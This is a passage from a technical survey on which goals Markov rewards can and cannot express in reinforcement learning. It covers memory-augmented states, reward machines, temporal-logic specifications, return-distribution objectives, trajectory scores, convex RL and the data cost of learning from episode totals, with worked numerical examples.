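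Skalse and Abate outline a way for an agent to learn modal goals, though they did not test it. While learning the main task, the agent also estimates how well it could perform certain other tasks from each state, such as returning to the start. The reward for the main task depends on these estimates. For example, to discourage the agent from approaching danger, the designer can define a side task that earns 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and subtract the side task's best achievable value from the main reward. If a run ends at the first unsafe state, the penalty is 1 at one step from danger, 0.7 at two steps, and about 0.04 at ten steps.

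One proposal for preserving the agent's ability to go back is to multiply the main reward by a number that falls to 0 when going back is impossible. But if the main reward includes penalties, such as −1 for each step, the agent can eliminate them by making it impossible to go back.

### Ranking every policy or finding the best one

Some of Skalse and Abate's negative results no longer hold if only the best policy matters. With lexicographic priorities, a designer who knows the environment can add the second objective to the first with a weight small enough that the optimal policies are exactly the lexicographically best ones. If only deterministic memoryless policies count, as in the work of Abel and colleagues, this method reproduces the entire lexicographic ranking. There are finitely many such policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in the first objective, and the designer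 can choose a weight small enough that the second objective never overrides it.

| Goal | Can a Markov reward function single out the best policies in a known environment? |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic priorities | Yes, with a small enough weight on the second objective |
| Worst case or constraint | Not if the best policy must randomise, because others then tie with it |
| Variance penalty or different discounts | Not if the best policy needs memory |
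| Modal goal | Yes, and it can rank all the other policies correctly too |

A designer may also use a single reward function to approximate several objectives that it cannot fully express. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose, in the worst case, from this approximation.

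## Adding memory to the state or the reward

In many of the tasks that Markov rewards cannot express, whether a step is good depends on something that happened earlier and that the current state does not record. The designer can add a memory of it. Abel and colleagues left this option out of their study, partly because it raises the question of whether the state must change too. If only the reward uses the memory, the designer can express the goal, but the agent may be unable to see what its rewards depend on. If the state includes the memory, the rewards are Markov again and the usual learning algorithms apply.

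### One remembered action

In the XOR task, the agent alternates between a left and a right state, and Alice wants it to use each action in exactly one of them. Suppose she splits the right state into "right after a₁" and "right after a₂". She rewards a₂ in the first and a₁ in the second with 1, and everything else with 0. With γ = 1/2, π₁₂ and π₂₁ earn 1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so each has value 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The other two policies earn nothing, so adding one bit of memory to the state makes the task expressible, even in the strict sense.

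The impossibility proof no longer applies, because π₁₂ and π₂₂ both take a₂ on the right but now do so in different states.

A larger state also allows new policies, which Alice never ranked. For example, an agent can toss a coin to choose its action on each visit to the left, then take the other action on the right. This policy also has a value of 2/3, although over time it uses both actions in both states. Alice can exclude it by recording the first action of the run instead of the latest one. She then gives a reward of 1 for repeating that action on the left and 1 for taking the other action on the right. This requires five states: the start, and a left and a right state for each possible first action. π₁₂ and π₂₁ now have a value of 1, the coin tosser has 3/4, and π₁₁ and π₂₂ have 1/3.

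The same construction works for any history-dependent reward. The designer chooses a set of memory values, a starting value and an update rule m′ = u(m, s, a, s′). The new state is the pair (s, m), with transition probabilities

P((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if m′ = u(m, s, a, s′), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is Markov on these pairs if m contains everything about the past that the reward depends on. Storing the whole history always achieves this, but then no state recurs within a run, so the agent has little chance to learn from repetition. A smaller memory is often enough, because two histories that end in the same state can share a memory value if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after either one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, study how to convey a history-dependent reward to an agent that responds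 only to its current state.

Memory does not help with modal goals such as "never go anywhere you cannot return from", because they depend on what the agent could do, not only on what it has done.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives designers a compact way to write down such a memory. A reward machine is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them according to its input. The input is a list of the events that have just occurred, such as "coffee" or "office", which a labelling function computes from the environment's states and actions. In a simple reward machine, each move of the automaton gives a number as the reward. In the general version, each internal state supplies a Markov reward function, which applies while the machine is in that state.

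Their running example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot picks up coffee, then moves to a second state, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward.

A smaller errand shows how the machine and the environment combine. A corridor has three squares: the office, the hall and the kitchen. The robot starts in the hall, can move left or right, and earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee from the kitchen to the office. The discount factor is 0.9. The machine has three states, and pairing them with the squares gives a product with nine states, five of which the robot can reach.

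| | No coffee yet | Carrying coffee | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | go right | cannot occur | finished |
| Hall | go right (start) | go left | cannot occur |
| Kitchen | cannot occur | go left | cannot occur |

The policy in the table delivers the coffee on the third move and is worth 0.9² = 0.81. A robot that sees only its square cannot follow this policy, because the correct move in the hall depends on whether it has the coffee. If it always goes right from the hall, it shuttles between the hall and the kitchen. If it always goes left, it never reaches the kitchen. Its best memoryless policy is to toss a fair coin in the hall to choose a direction, which is worth about 0.57.

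An optimal memoryless policy on the product is also optimal for the original errand among policies with any amount of memory. The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the product is an ordinary environment with a Markov reward function, and some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal there. A robot can follow this policy in the real corridor by updating the machine as it goes, because the history determines the machine's state. Every policy produces the same runs, with the same probabilities and rewards, in the corridor and in the product, so no policy can do better in the corridor than one that is optimal in the product.

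A finite automaton can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, such as "coffee at some point, then the office". Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a state. It can reward the third visit, which requires counting only to three, but a reward equal to the number of visits so far would need infinitely many machine states.

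### Goals written in temporal logic

Designers can also write the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic and have a program build the reward machine. The logic combines statements about single steps using operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The errand becomes "eventually coffee, and from then on eventually the office". If every run has a finite length, a program can translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. Adding a reward of 1 in the accepting states turns the automaton into a reward machine.

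An agent with such rewards gets nothing until it has satisfied the whole formula. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, therefore use a version of the logic in which formulas have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not" subtracts the degree from 1, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, "eventually" takes the largest over time and "always" takes the smallest. Their monitors keep the running values in registers. If a robot's closeness to the office is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 over three steps, the monitor for "eventually at the office" gives rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, while a true-or-false monitor gives none. In their experiments, agents with graded rewards completed at least as much of the task as agents with true-or-false rewards, and in some environments they completed more and learned faster.

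But the graded rewards can change which runs are better. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that stands at closeness 0.8 from the start and never arrives earns 8 over an endless run, while one that scores 0 for three steps and then arrives earns 7.29.

Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of states and transitions needed to build a monitor grows only linearly with the length of the formula. They also state that a memoryless policy on the product of monitor and environment is enough. But their product leaves out the registers, and in their definition the monitor's own state advances the same way whatever the robot does. A robot in the hall needs the registers to know whether it has already fetched the coffee. A memoryless policy is therefore enough only if the state includes the register values, which can be far more numerous than the monitor's states.

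Someone must also write a labelling function that recognises "coffee" and "office" in each new environment. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that this code has to be general enough for many tasks yet specific enough for each one. A simple reward machine cannot reward arrival at a particular square unless that square has a label, though the general version can, because it contains ordinary reward functions. Krug and Neider's machines instead test the raw state with conditions such as "the horizontal coordinate is at least 10". Their agents performed as well as agents with ordinary reward machines, without any labels from the environment.

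Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep rewards for the agent's main task and use temporal logic only for rules about how to carry it out. A rule might require the agent to reach its goal and avoid a pit with probability at least 0.5. Their algorithm searches for better policies among those that obey the rule, without building a product with an automaton, but it may stop at a local optimum.

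### Remembering the reward so far

As the square-root example showed, a cautious agent may have to know how much reward it has already collected. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add this information to the state as a number called the stock, which Bäuerle and Ott had introduced in 2011. The designer chooses the initial stock c₀, and each reward then updates it:

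cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ

The division by γ converts past rewards into the units of the current step. If Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, it follows that

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ · (cₜ + Gₜ)

A designer who wants a return of exactly 2 can set c₀ to −2. Both sides of the equation are then 0 when the return is 2, so the negative of the stock is the amount the agent still has to earn. The cleaning robot, with γ = 1/2, can hit this target as follows.

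| Step | Place | Stock | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dock | −2 | leave | −1 |
| 1 | Floor | −6 | stay | 4 |
| 2 | Floor | −4 | stay | 4 |
| 3 | Floor | 0 | leave | −1 |
| 4 | Dock | −2 | leave, as at step 0 | −1 |

After four steps the robot is back at the dock with its original stock, so it repeats the cycle forever, and its return is exactly 2. The policy is memoryless on pairs of place and stock, although on the floor it sometimes stays and sometimes leaves. The coin-tossing robot from the first section also has an expected return of 2, but none of its runs has a return of 2, and their returns differ from 2 by an average of 1.

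Ávila Pires and colleagues express various goals by choosing a function f and maximising the expected value of f(c₀ + G₀). Their algorithms compute the whole distribution of returns, not just its average, for each pair of state and stock. They prove that the algorithms find optimal or nearly optimal policies under the conditions in the last column.

| Goal | f(x) | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
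| Small average distance from a target return | minus the absolute value of x | runs of limited length, and endless discounted runs |
| Best average over the worst 10% (say) of runs | x if negative, otherwise 0 | the same |
| Small average squared distance from a target | −x² | runs of limited length |
| High probability of exceeding a threshold | 1 if x is above 0, otherwise 0 | runs of limited length |
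| High probability of exceeding it by a margin c | 1 if x is above c, otherwise 0 | runs of limited length without discounting |

The second goal is conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure of risk in finance. To optimise it, the designer must also find the right initial stock.

Endless runs are a problem for the threshold goal because discounting never reduces a positive reward to zero. Suppose an agent can wait, which earns 0, or act, which earns 1 and ends the run, and its goal is a return above 0. Acting now achieves the goal, but so does waiting one step and then acting. Waiting therefore ties with acting at every step, so an algorithm that compares actions one step at a time can produce an agent that waits forever.

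In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that, for runs of fixed length, any policy can be replaced by one that depends only on the step number, the current state and the reward so far (the stock), with exactly the same distribution of returns. This holds however much of the history the original policy uses. An agent therefore needs no memory beyond the step number and the stock for any goal that concerns only this distribution, such as the variance penalty.

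Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a neural network this way on the video game Pong. They could get a single trained agent to reach various specific scores by setting the stock.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways to state an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can, and they determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The policies they rank depend only on the environment's state, so a reward machine can rank policies by events that the policies have no memory of.

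Temporal logic can express orderings of policies that reward machines cannot. Suppose the goal is "eventually leave the dock". A robot that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step satisfies this with probability 1, just like a robot that leaves at once. The probability of satisfying the goal drops from 1 to 0 when the chance of leaving at each step reaches zero. Values under a reward machine change continuously with the policy, so a reward machine that gives the same value to every robot with some chance of leaving must also give that value to a robot that never leaves.

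Markov rewards can in turn express orderings that temporal logic cannot. A formula is either true or false of a run, so in an environment without chance it gives every deterministic policy a value of 0 or 1, and it cannot rank three such policies without a tie. The cleaning robot's rewards can, because they give the three policies values of 3, 0 and −2. Average reward per step ignores anything that happens only in the first part of an endless run, whereas Markov rewards and temporal logic can both take it into account.

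Subramani and colleagues conclude that no option is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They proved the comparisons of expressive power, but their claim about optimisation is a judgement. They suspect that the most expressive options are intractable in general, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to later research. The most expressive option is to write down the desired ordering of policies, which requires the designer to rank infinitely many of them.

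### What the memory costs

Memory multiplies the number of states. Krug and Neider's test grid has 15 × 11 = 165 positions. If a task has three stages in a fixed order, the state must include both the position and the current stage, which makes 495 states. If a robot instead has ten errands that it may do in any order, it must remember which ones it has done. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of completed errands, so the same grid needs 168,960 states.

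Knowing the reward machine offsets part of this. After one real step, the agent can compute what reward the machine would have given in each of its other states, and update its estimates for all of them. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning. The agent needs less experience, but it still has to store and update every estimate.

The stock can take far more values than a typical reward machine has states. Lazzati and Metelli note that if every trajectory has a different return, the number of possible totals reaches (SA)^(H−1) for S states, A actions and H steps. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. To reduce this number, they round each reward to a multiple of a small number θ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and θ is 0.01, about 1,000 totals remain. Rounding then shifts the distribution of returns by at most Hθ = 0.1, measured as the average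 distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Temporal-logic goals over endless runs have a further problem that no amount of memory solves. Suppose the goal is "never enter the fire", and the agent must choose one of two actions to repeat forever. One action is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the fire at each step. The first satisfies the goal with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. A learner that tries the risky action 10,000 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing a slip, so it will usually have to guess. However many trials the learner gets, the slip probability could be so small that it will probably never see one. With a discounted reward, the same mistake matters much less. If the penalty for the fire is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, choosing the risky action lowers the expected return by about 0.0001.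 Limiting the length of the runs has a similar effect.

The agent must also be able to observe the added memory. If the designer of the coffee errand hides the reward machine's state from the robot, the robot sees only its square, and entering the office sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason it can see. Without a memory of its own, the robot can do no better than the coin toss.

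Krug and Neider's second algorithm tries to reconstruct the missing memory from such inconsistencies. The agent starts with a one-state symbolic reward machine as a guess and learns a policy for it. When an actual reward differs from the machine's prediction, the algorithm stores the trajectory as a counterexample, builds a new machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far, and resumes learning. The agent can thus learn both the machine and the policy from ordinary states and rewards, but the user must still supply either the conditions that the machine may test or templates for them.

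## What a single score for the whole trajectory can and cannot express

A designer can also leave the state unchanged and score the whole trajectory once, at the end. If the score can be any function of the trajectory, it can express many goals that Markov rewards cannot, including the XOR task. But a score that is just the sum of Markov rewards the learner never sees separately can express no more goals than those rewards could.

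### A hidden sum of step rewards

Showing a learner only the total reward, and not the reward at each step, does not change the value of any policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Tasks that Markov rewards cannot express therefore still cannot be expressed.

The average label over a policy's runs is still the policy's value when the labels are noisy, as long as each label equals the run's total reward on average. For example, a run with a total of 3 might have a label of 2 half the time and 4 otherwise. Ren and Xie (2026) study this kind of label in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, where the learner has only a fixed collection of recorded runs.

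Ren and Xie also consider learners that see only which of two runs a person prefers. The probability that the person prefers a given run depends on the difference between the two runs' total rewards. The learner therefore cannot tell whether 5 points have been added to every total, but adding them would not change which policy is best.

The assumption that the labels come from a hidden sum can be wrong, however. Suppose the labels follow the XOR task, with 1 for runs that use different actions on the left and on the right and 0 for the others, and the four combinations are equally common in the data. A learner uses least squares to fit step rewards whose sums are as close as possible to these labels. The average label is one half whether a run uses a₁ or a₂ on the left, and the same is true on the right. The best fit therefore gives every run a total of one half, so the learner rates all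 policies as equally good.

### Scoring the XOR task

If the score may be any function of the trajectory, the XOR task of Abel and colleagues is easy to express. Suppose each episode lasts two steps, one on the left and one on the right, and Alice gives a score of 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. Then π₁₂ and π₂₁ have a value of 1, and π₁₁ and π₂₂ have a value of 0, so the score expresses the task even in the strict sense.

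Learning from this score can be harder than stating it. A memoryless policy takes a₁ with some probability p on the left and some probability q on the right. It succeeds if it takes a₁ and then a₂, or a₂ and then a₁, so its expected score is

J(p, q) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The two optima are p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1. Many algorithms improve a policy by moving p and q in the direction in which the expected score rises fastest, given by the derivatives

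∂J/∂p = 1 − 2q and ∂J/∂q = 1 − 2p

Both derivatives are zero at p = q = 1/2, where the policy tosses a fair coin in each state. This is a natural starting point, but the algorithm has no gradient to follow there. If the agent tosses a coin on the right, both actions on the left succeed half the time, so neither looks better. With Markov rewards of x₁ and x₂ for the actions on the left, the derivative with respect to p would be x₁ − x₂, whatever the agent did on the right.

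The flat point is a saddle point, so a learner will not stay there for long. The expected score can also be written as 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), so it rises when p and q move away from one half in opposite directions. The learner estimates the derivatives from random runs, and errors in these estimates will soon move it off the flat point. If q falls to 0.4, for example, the derivative with respect to p becomes 0.2. The learner then raises p, and with p above one half, lowering q further also increases the score. Chance determines which of the two optima the learner reaches.

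### When the best policy needs memory

Memoryless policies can reach the highest possible score in the XOR task, but some other trajectory scores require memory to maximize. Suppose an agent sees a red or a green light, with equal probability, and then enters a room with a red and a green button. It scores 1 if it presses the button that matches the light, but the state in the room does not show the light's color. An agent that remembers the light can always score 1, while an agent without memory averages one half. With Markov rewards, some memoryless policy is always optimal.

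Chatterji and colleagues point out that a learner may need memory even if the score comes from a sum. In their model, each run has a hidden total z, which may be a sum over steps, and the run is labelled "good" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the logistic function. The learner maximises the expected number of good labels, not the expected total.

For example, suppose the total is first set to −3 or 3 with equal probability. In both cases the agent then reaches the same state, where it can leave the total unchanged or take an even gamble that adds or subtracts 2.

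| Total so far | Chance of "good" if it leaves the total alone | Chance of "good" if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The best policy takes risks when it is behind and plays safe when it is ahead. It gets a good label about 55% of the time, compared with exactly 50% for every memoryless policy. All these policies have an expected total of 0, so a learner that maximised the expected total would have no basis for choosing between them.

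The learner in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* maximises the average grade, and its best policy may likewise depend on the whole history. In practice, the researchers search only among memoryless policies, because keeping the history, or even a compressed version of it, often becomes intractable in long episodes. In the light-and-buttons example, this restriction would halve the achievable score.

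An agent that commits to a complete plan at the start has nothing to remember. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a robot arm this way in *MoRe-ERL*. The policy adjusts a planned motion by choosing the parameters of a whole curve at once, for instance to avoid another moving robot. Since the learner assigns credit to the complete motion, the rewards need not be Markov. In the XOR task, such an agent would choose directly among the four pairs of actions. But an agent that plans this way cannot react to events during the motion unless it plans again.

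The problem also disappears if the state already contains the whole history, as it can for a program that writes a text piece by piece. Given a representation that distinguishes all beginnings of a sequence, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits any score for the complete sequence into step rewards that depend only on the sequence so far.

### Products, minima and maxima

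Many trajectory scores combine step rewards in some way other than adding them. Ren and Xie's main example is a task in which every stage must succeed. Each stage earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the score is the product of these rewards, which is 1 only if no stage fails.

Sums are convenient because the return from any step is the reward for that step plus the (discounted) return from the next. This recursion, the Bellman equation, lets a learner evaluate a policy without listing all its trajectories. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives similar recursions for many other scores. Some require the learner to keep more than one running number. To compute a mean, for example, it keeps the sum and count of the rewards, and divides the sum by the count at the end.

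In an environment without chance, these recursions give the exact score of any deterministic policy. With chance, a learner that stores only the average later score can compute the wrong value. Suppose the current reward is 5 and the lowest later reward will be 0 or 10, with equal probability. The lowest reward overall is then 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. But the learner stores 5, the average of 0 and 10, and computes the minimum of 5 and 5, which is 5. Products don't have this problem, because 5 × 0 and 5 × 10 average 25, which is also 5 times the average later score.

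Ren and Xie note that a recursion on averages is correct for every distribution of the later score v only if it has the form a·v + b, where a and b may depend on the current reward r.

| Score for the run | Recursion | Correct if v is an average? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | r + v | Yes |
| Product | r · v | Yes |
| Minimum | min(r, v) | Not in general |
| Maximum | max(r, v) | Not in general |
| Log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum | log(eʳ + eᵛ) | Not in general |
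| Variance of the rewards within the run | Uses their number, sum and sum of squares | Not in general |

According to Tang and colleagues, a 2006 method by Quah and Quek was meant to maximise the expected value of the highest reward, but it swapped the expectation and the maximum and in effect maximised the highest expected reward. Tang and colleagues avoid this error when evaluating a policy by tracking the whole distribution of the running numbers. They leave a full treatment of environments that involve chance to later work.

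When outcomes are random, an agent can also need memory because the better choice may depend on past rewards. Suppose an agent's score is its lowest reward, and it must choose between a certain reward of 4 and an even chance of 3 or 10. If its lowest reward so far is 4, the certain option gives a score of 4 and the gamble averages 3.5. If its lowest reward so far is 10, the certain option still gives 4, but the gamble averages 6.5.

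Maximizing the product of successes doesn't require remembering the product so far, because it multiplies the value of every option equally. The objective can even be written as a Markov reward if the discount can vary between transitions, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Each success gives a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, while a failure gives a reward of −1 and a discount of 0, so later rewards don't count. The total is 0 if every stage succeeds and −1 otherwise, which is the product minus 1. Although this objective is easy to express, learning it from final results alone can take exponentially many runs.

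Even when nothing is random, a recursion for evaluating policies doesn't guarantee one for finding the best policy. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other from every state. When a trajectory is scored by its mean reward, such a policy may not exist. Suppose an agent earns 0 on its first step and then chooses between a single reward of 3 and two rewards of 2.9. From the second step, the single reward gives the higher mean, 3 rather than 2.9. From the start, the two smaller rewards give the higher mean, about 1.93 rather than 1.5, so no policy is optimal from both states.

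The choice of score can change behaviour considerably even when the step rewards stay the same. Tang and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. An agent that maximised its highest single reward fired its thrusters aggressively and risked crashing, while one that maximised its lowest reward descended cautiously. An agent penalised for variance in its rewards stayed in the air until the attempt ended, because landing and crashing both produce extreme rewards.

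Subramani and colleagues prove that every trajectory score is some function of a Markov return, because step rewards can encode the trajectory. In the XOR task, let the reward be 1 for a₁ and 2 for a₂, with a discount factor of 0.1. The four possible returns are 1.1, 1.2, 2.1 and 2.2, and each identifies one pair of actions. Alice needs a function that equals 1 at 1.2 and 2.1 and 0 at 1.1 and 2.2. This function rises and then falls, unlike an ordinary utility function, which always rises with the return. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on allowing arbitrary functions, which may limit its practical significance.

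### The limits of an average

If f(τ) is the score of trajectory τ, the expected score of a policy is

J(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) · f(τ)

A policy's value is the average of the trajectory scores, weighted by the probability of each trajectory under that policy. Two policies that produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities therefore have the same value under every trajectory score. For example, the honest guard and the corrupt guard still have the same value if nobody ever offers them a bribe.

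The formula is linear in the trajectory probabilities, just as the value under a Markov reward is linear in the visit counts. The trajectory probabilities contain more information than the visit counts. For example, three agents in the XOR task each take each action half the time in each state, so every Markov reward function gives them the same value.

| How the agent chooses | Expected XOR score |
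|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on the left, then takes the other action on the right | 1 |
| Tosses a separate coin in each state | 1/2 |
| Tosses a coin on the left, then repeats the same action on the right | 0 |

Only the agent with separate coins is memoryless. Subramani and colleagues prove that two memoryless policies with the same visit counts also have the same trajectory probabilities, so two agents can differ in this way only if at least one has memory.

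Because of this linearity, an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies gets the average of their values, so no trajectory score can make the coin toss better than both policies. A trajectory score need not satisfy temporal γ-indifference, but it must still satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence.

Subramani and colleagues describe a goal that a single score cannot express for this reason. The goal is for a particular trajectory to occur with probability at least 0.5, and all probabilities from 0.5 up are equally good. Suppose only one other trajectory is possible. If the desired one has probability x, the expected score has the form a + bx. For 0.5 and 1 to be equally good, b must be zero, but then a probability of 0 is just as good. Constraints on expected rewards cannot be expressed for the same reason.

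A trajectory score also cannot express the lowest of several expected totals. The cleaning robot's dock policy and floor policy each earn 2 points of one kind and none of the other, so the lower expected total is 0 for both. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them expects 1 point of each kind, so its lower expected total is 1. No trajectory score can rank the coin toss above both policies. Alice can score each run by the lower of its two totals, but the coin toss is then worth 0, because every run lacks one kind of point.

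### Convex reinforcement learning

Convex reinforcement learning studies goals that are functions of the visitation vector, including some that a trajectory score cannot express. Zahavy and colleagues rescale the vector so that its entries add up to 1, then minimise a convex function of it. Other researchers equivalently maximise a concave function and call the field concave-utility reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the function is linear. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an imitation example in which the objective is minus the squared distance between the agent's visit frequencies and an expert's.

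Another example is exploration, where the agent should spread its visits as evenly as possible. A common measure of evenness is the entropy of the visit frequencies, −Σ d log₂ d. Suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms in each run. If it always chooses the same room, the entropy is 0. If it tosses a fair coin, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. But with a single score for each trajectory, the coin toss's expected score is the average of the two rooms' scores, so it can tie with the two fixed choices but cannot beat both.

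Zahavy and colleagues use entropy to prove that a fixed Markov reward function cannot reproduce every convex goal. Every such reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, but maximizing entropy may require a stochastic one. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) likewise observes that an equivalent fixed reward on states and actions may not exist.

A reward that changes during training can work instead. Zahavy and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a player that sets the rewards and a player that learns a policy to maximise them. For entropy, the reward for a room is −ln d plus a constant, where d is the room's share of visits so far. If the agent has spent 80% of its visits in room A and 20% in room B, the rewards, leaving out the constant, are about 0.22 for A and 1.61 for B, so the agent goes to B. As this repeats, the average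 visit frequencies approach an even split. With suitable algorithms for both players, the gap to the best possible objective value after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K.

Once the split is even, both rooms give the same reward and every policy is optimal, so a new agent trained on the final reward function has no incentive to choose between the rooms with equal probability. The solution is the average of the policies from all the rounds, which an agent can follow by picking one of them at random at the start of each run.

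A policy that visits states evenly across many runs may not visit them evenly within one run. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between applying the function to expected visits and applying it to the actual visits in a limited number of runs. Using expected visits amounts to assuming infinitely many runs. Both versions have the same optimal policy for ordinary rewards, but for convex goals, a policy that is optimal over infinitely many runs can be much worse over a few.

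To see the difference, suppose a robot enters one of two rooms from a hall, comes back, and chooses a room again. If it tosses a coin each time, its expected visits are evenly split and have an entropy of 1 bit. But in half the runs it enters the same room twice, so the entropy within a single run averages only half a bit. A robot that remembers its first choice and then takes the other room gets 1 bit in every run. The entropy within a single run is a trajectory score, and here it equals the XOR score, with rooms in place of actions.

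### Scoring only the final outcome

A final-outcome score depends only on the end state or the finished product. In the two-step XOR task, the agent moves from left to right and back to the left whichever actions it takes. Every run ends in the same state, so every final-outcome score gives all four policies the same value.

Two drivers can reach the same parking space at the same time, with their cars in the same condition, even though one stopped at every red light and the other ran one without being caught. If the score depends only on the end state, both drives receive equal scores, and a learner has no reason to prefer the lawful one. Such a score can penalise only misconduct that leaves a trace in the end state, such as a dent or a speeding ticket.

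Markov rewards can express every final-outcome score, because without discounting a designer can set the reward for each step to the change in the state's value. But a final-outcome score cannot express every Markov reward. For example, if the state shows the traffic light, a Markov reward function can penalise running a red light at the moment it happens.

Ignoring the sequence of steps is useful when several sequences are equally acceptable. *TIER* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that solve problems by calling a series of software tools. A score based on similarity to a reference solution would penalise a system for doing two independent steps in the opposite order. TIER gives full marks to every sequence that works.

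If only the final answer is scored, a system whose first tool call was malformed gets the same score as one that made every call correctly but reached a wrong answer. TIER also checks whether the calls are correctly formatted, fit the tools' specifications and run, so these two failures can receive different scores. In the experiments, rewards based on a reference solution and rewards based only on the outcome both failed on tasks that required combining many tools.

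## How much more data return-only feedback requires

If the objective is a hidden sum of step rewards, a learner that sees only each episode's total can still find the best policy, but it may need more episodes than a learner that sees every reward. How many more depends on the number of steps per episode (the horizon, H), how noisy the totals are, and which episodes the learner sees. If the objective is not a sum, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H.

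### What the totals determine

Suppose each episode has two steps, one in a left state and one in a right state, with two actions in each. The unknown rewards are x₁ and x₂ on the left and y₁ and y₂ on the right, and there is no discounting. The four possible trajectories have these totals:

x₁ + y₁ = 5, x₁ + y₂ = 3, x₂ + y₁ = 4, x₂ + y₂ = 2

These are four equations in four unknowns, but the last one adds no information because it equals the second plus the third minus the first. The learner can work out that x₁ is 1 more than x₂ and that y₁ is 2 more than y₂, but not how much of each total came from the left. Rewards of 3 and 2 on the left with 2 and 0 on the right fit the totals, and so do 1 and 0 on the left with 4 and 2 on the right.

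The missing number has no effect on the policy ordering. Subtracting 2 from both left rewards and adding 2 to both right rewards leaves every trajectory's total the same. A policy's value is an average of these totals, so it stays the same too. If some trajectories could end after the left state, the division between left and right would matter, but the learner could then work it out from those trajectories' totals.

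In longer episodes, a few totals determine many others. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 trajectories, but the learner needs the totals of only 21, one trajectory and the 20 that differ from it in a single action. It can predict the rest by adding up the effects of the changes. This works only if the score is a sum. In the XOR task, the first three trajectories score 0, 1 and 1, so the learner would predict 2 for the fourth, which actually scores 0.

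### Learning from noisy totals

Rewards are usually noisy, so the learner has to estimate them from many episodes. Efroni and colleagues use least squares to fit step rewards to the episode totals, with a small penalty on large rewards so the answer is always unique. The method uses the agent's actual visits rather than its expected visits, so errors in the estimated transition probabilities do not distort the reward estimates.

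They measure performance by regret, the total value the agent loses while learning. If V* is the value of the best policy and πₖ is the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σₖ (V* − V^πₖ)

In most of the results below, regret over K episodes grows like √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. For example, if the regret is 10√K, the average loss falls to 0.1 after 10,000 episodes.

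With S states, A actions, step rewards between 0 and 1 and known transition probabilities, one of their algorithms has a regret of about SAH√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. This optimistic algorithm always tries the policy with the highest value consistent with the data, but finding that policy is computationally hard. A second algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards and follows the best policy for those noisy estimates, which is easy to compute. When it also has to learn the transition probabilities, its regret is about S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K.

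*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lowers the regret bound to √(SAH³K), which is nearly the best possible once K is large. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the factor in front of √K falls from about 72,000 to 566. When transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the best possible regret for a learner that sees every step reward has the same form, so in the long run an agent that explores for itself may lose little by seeing only totals.

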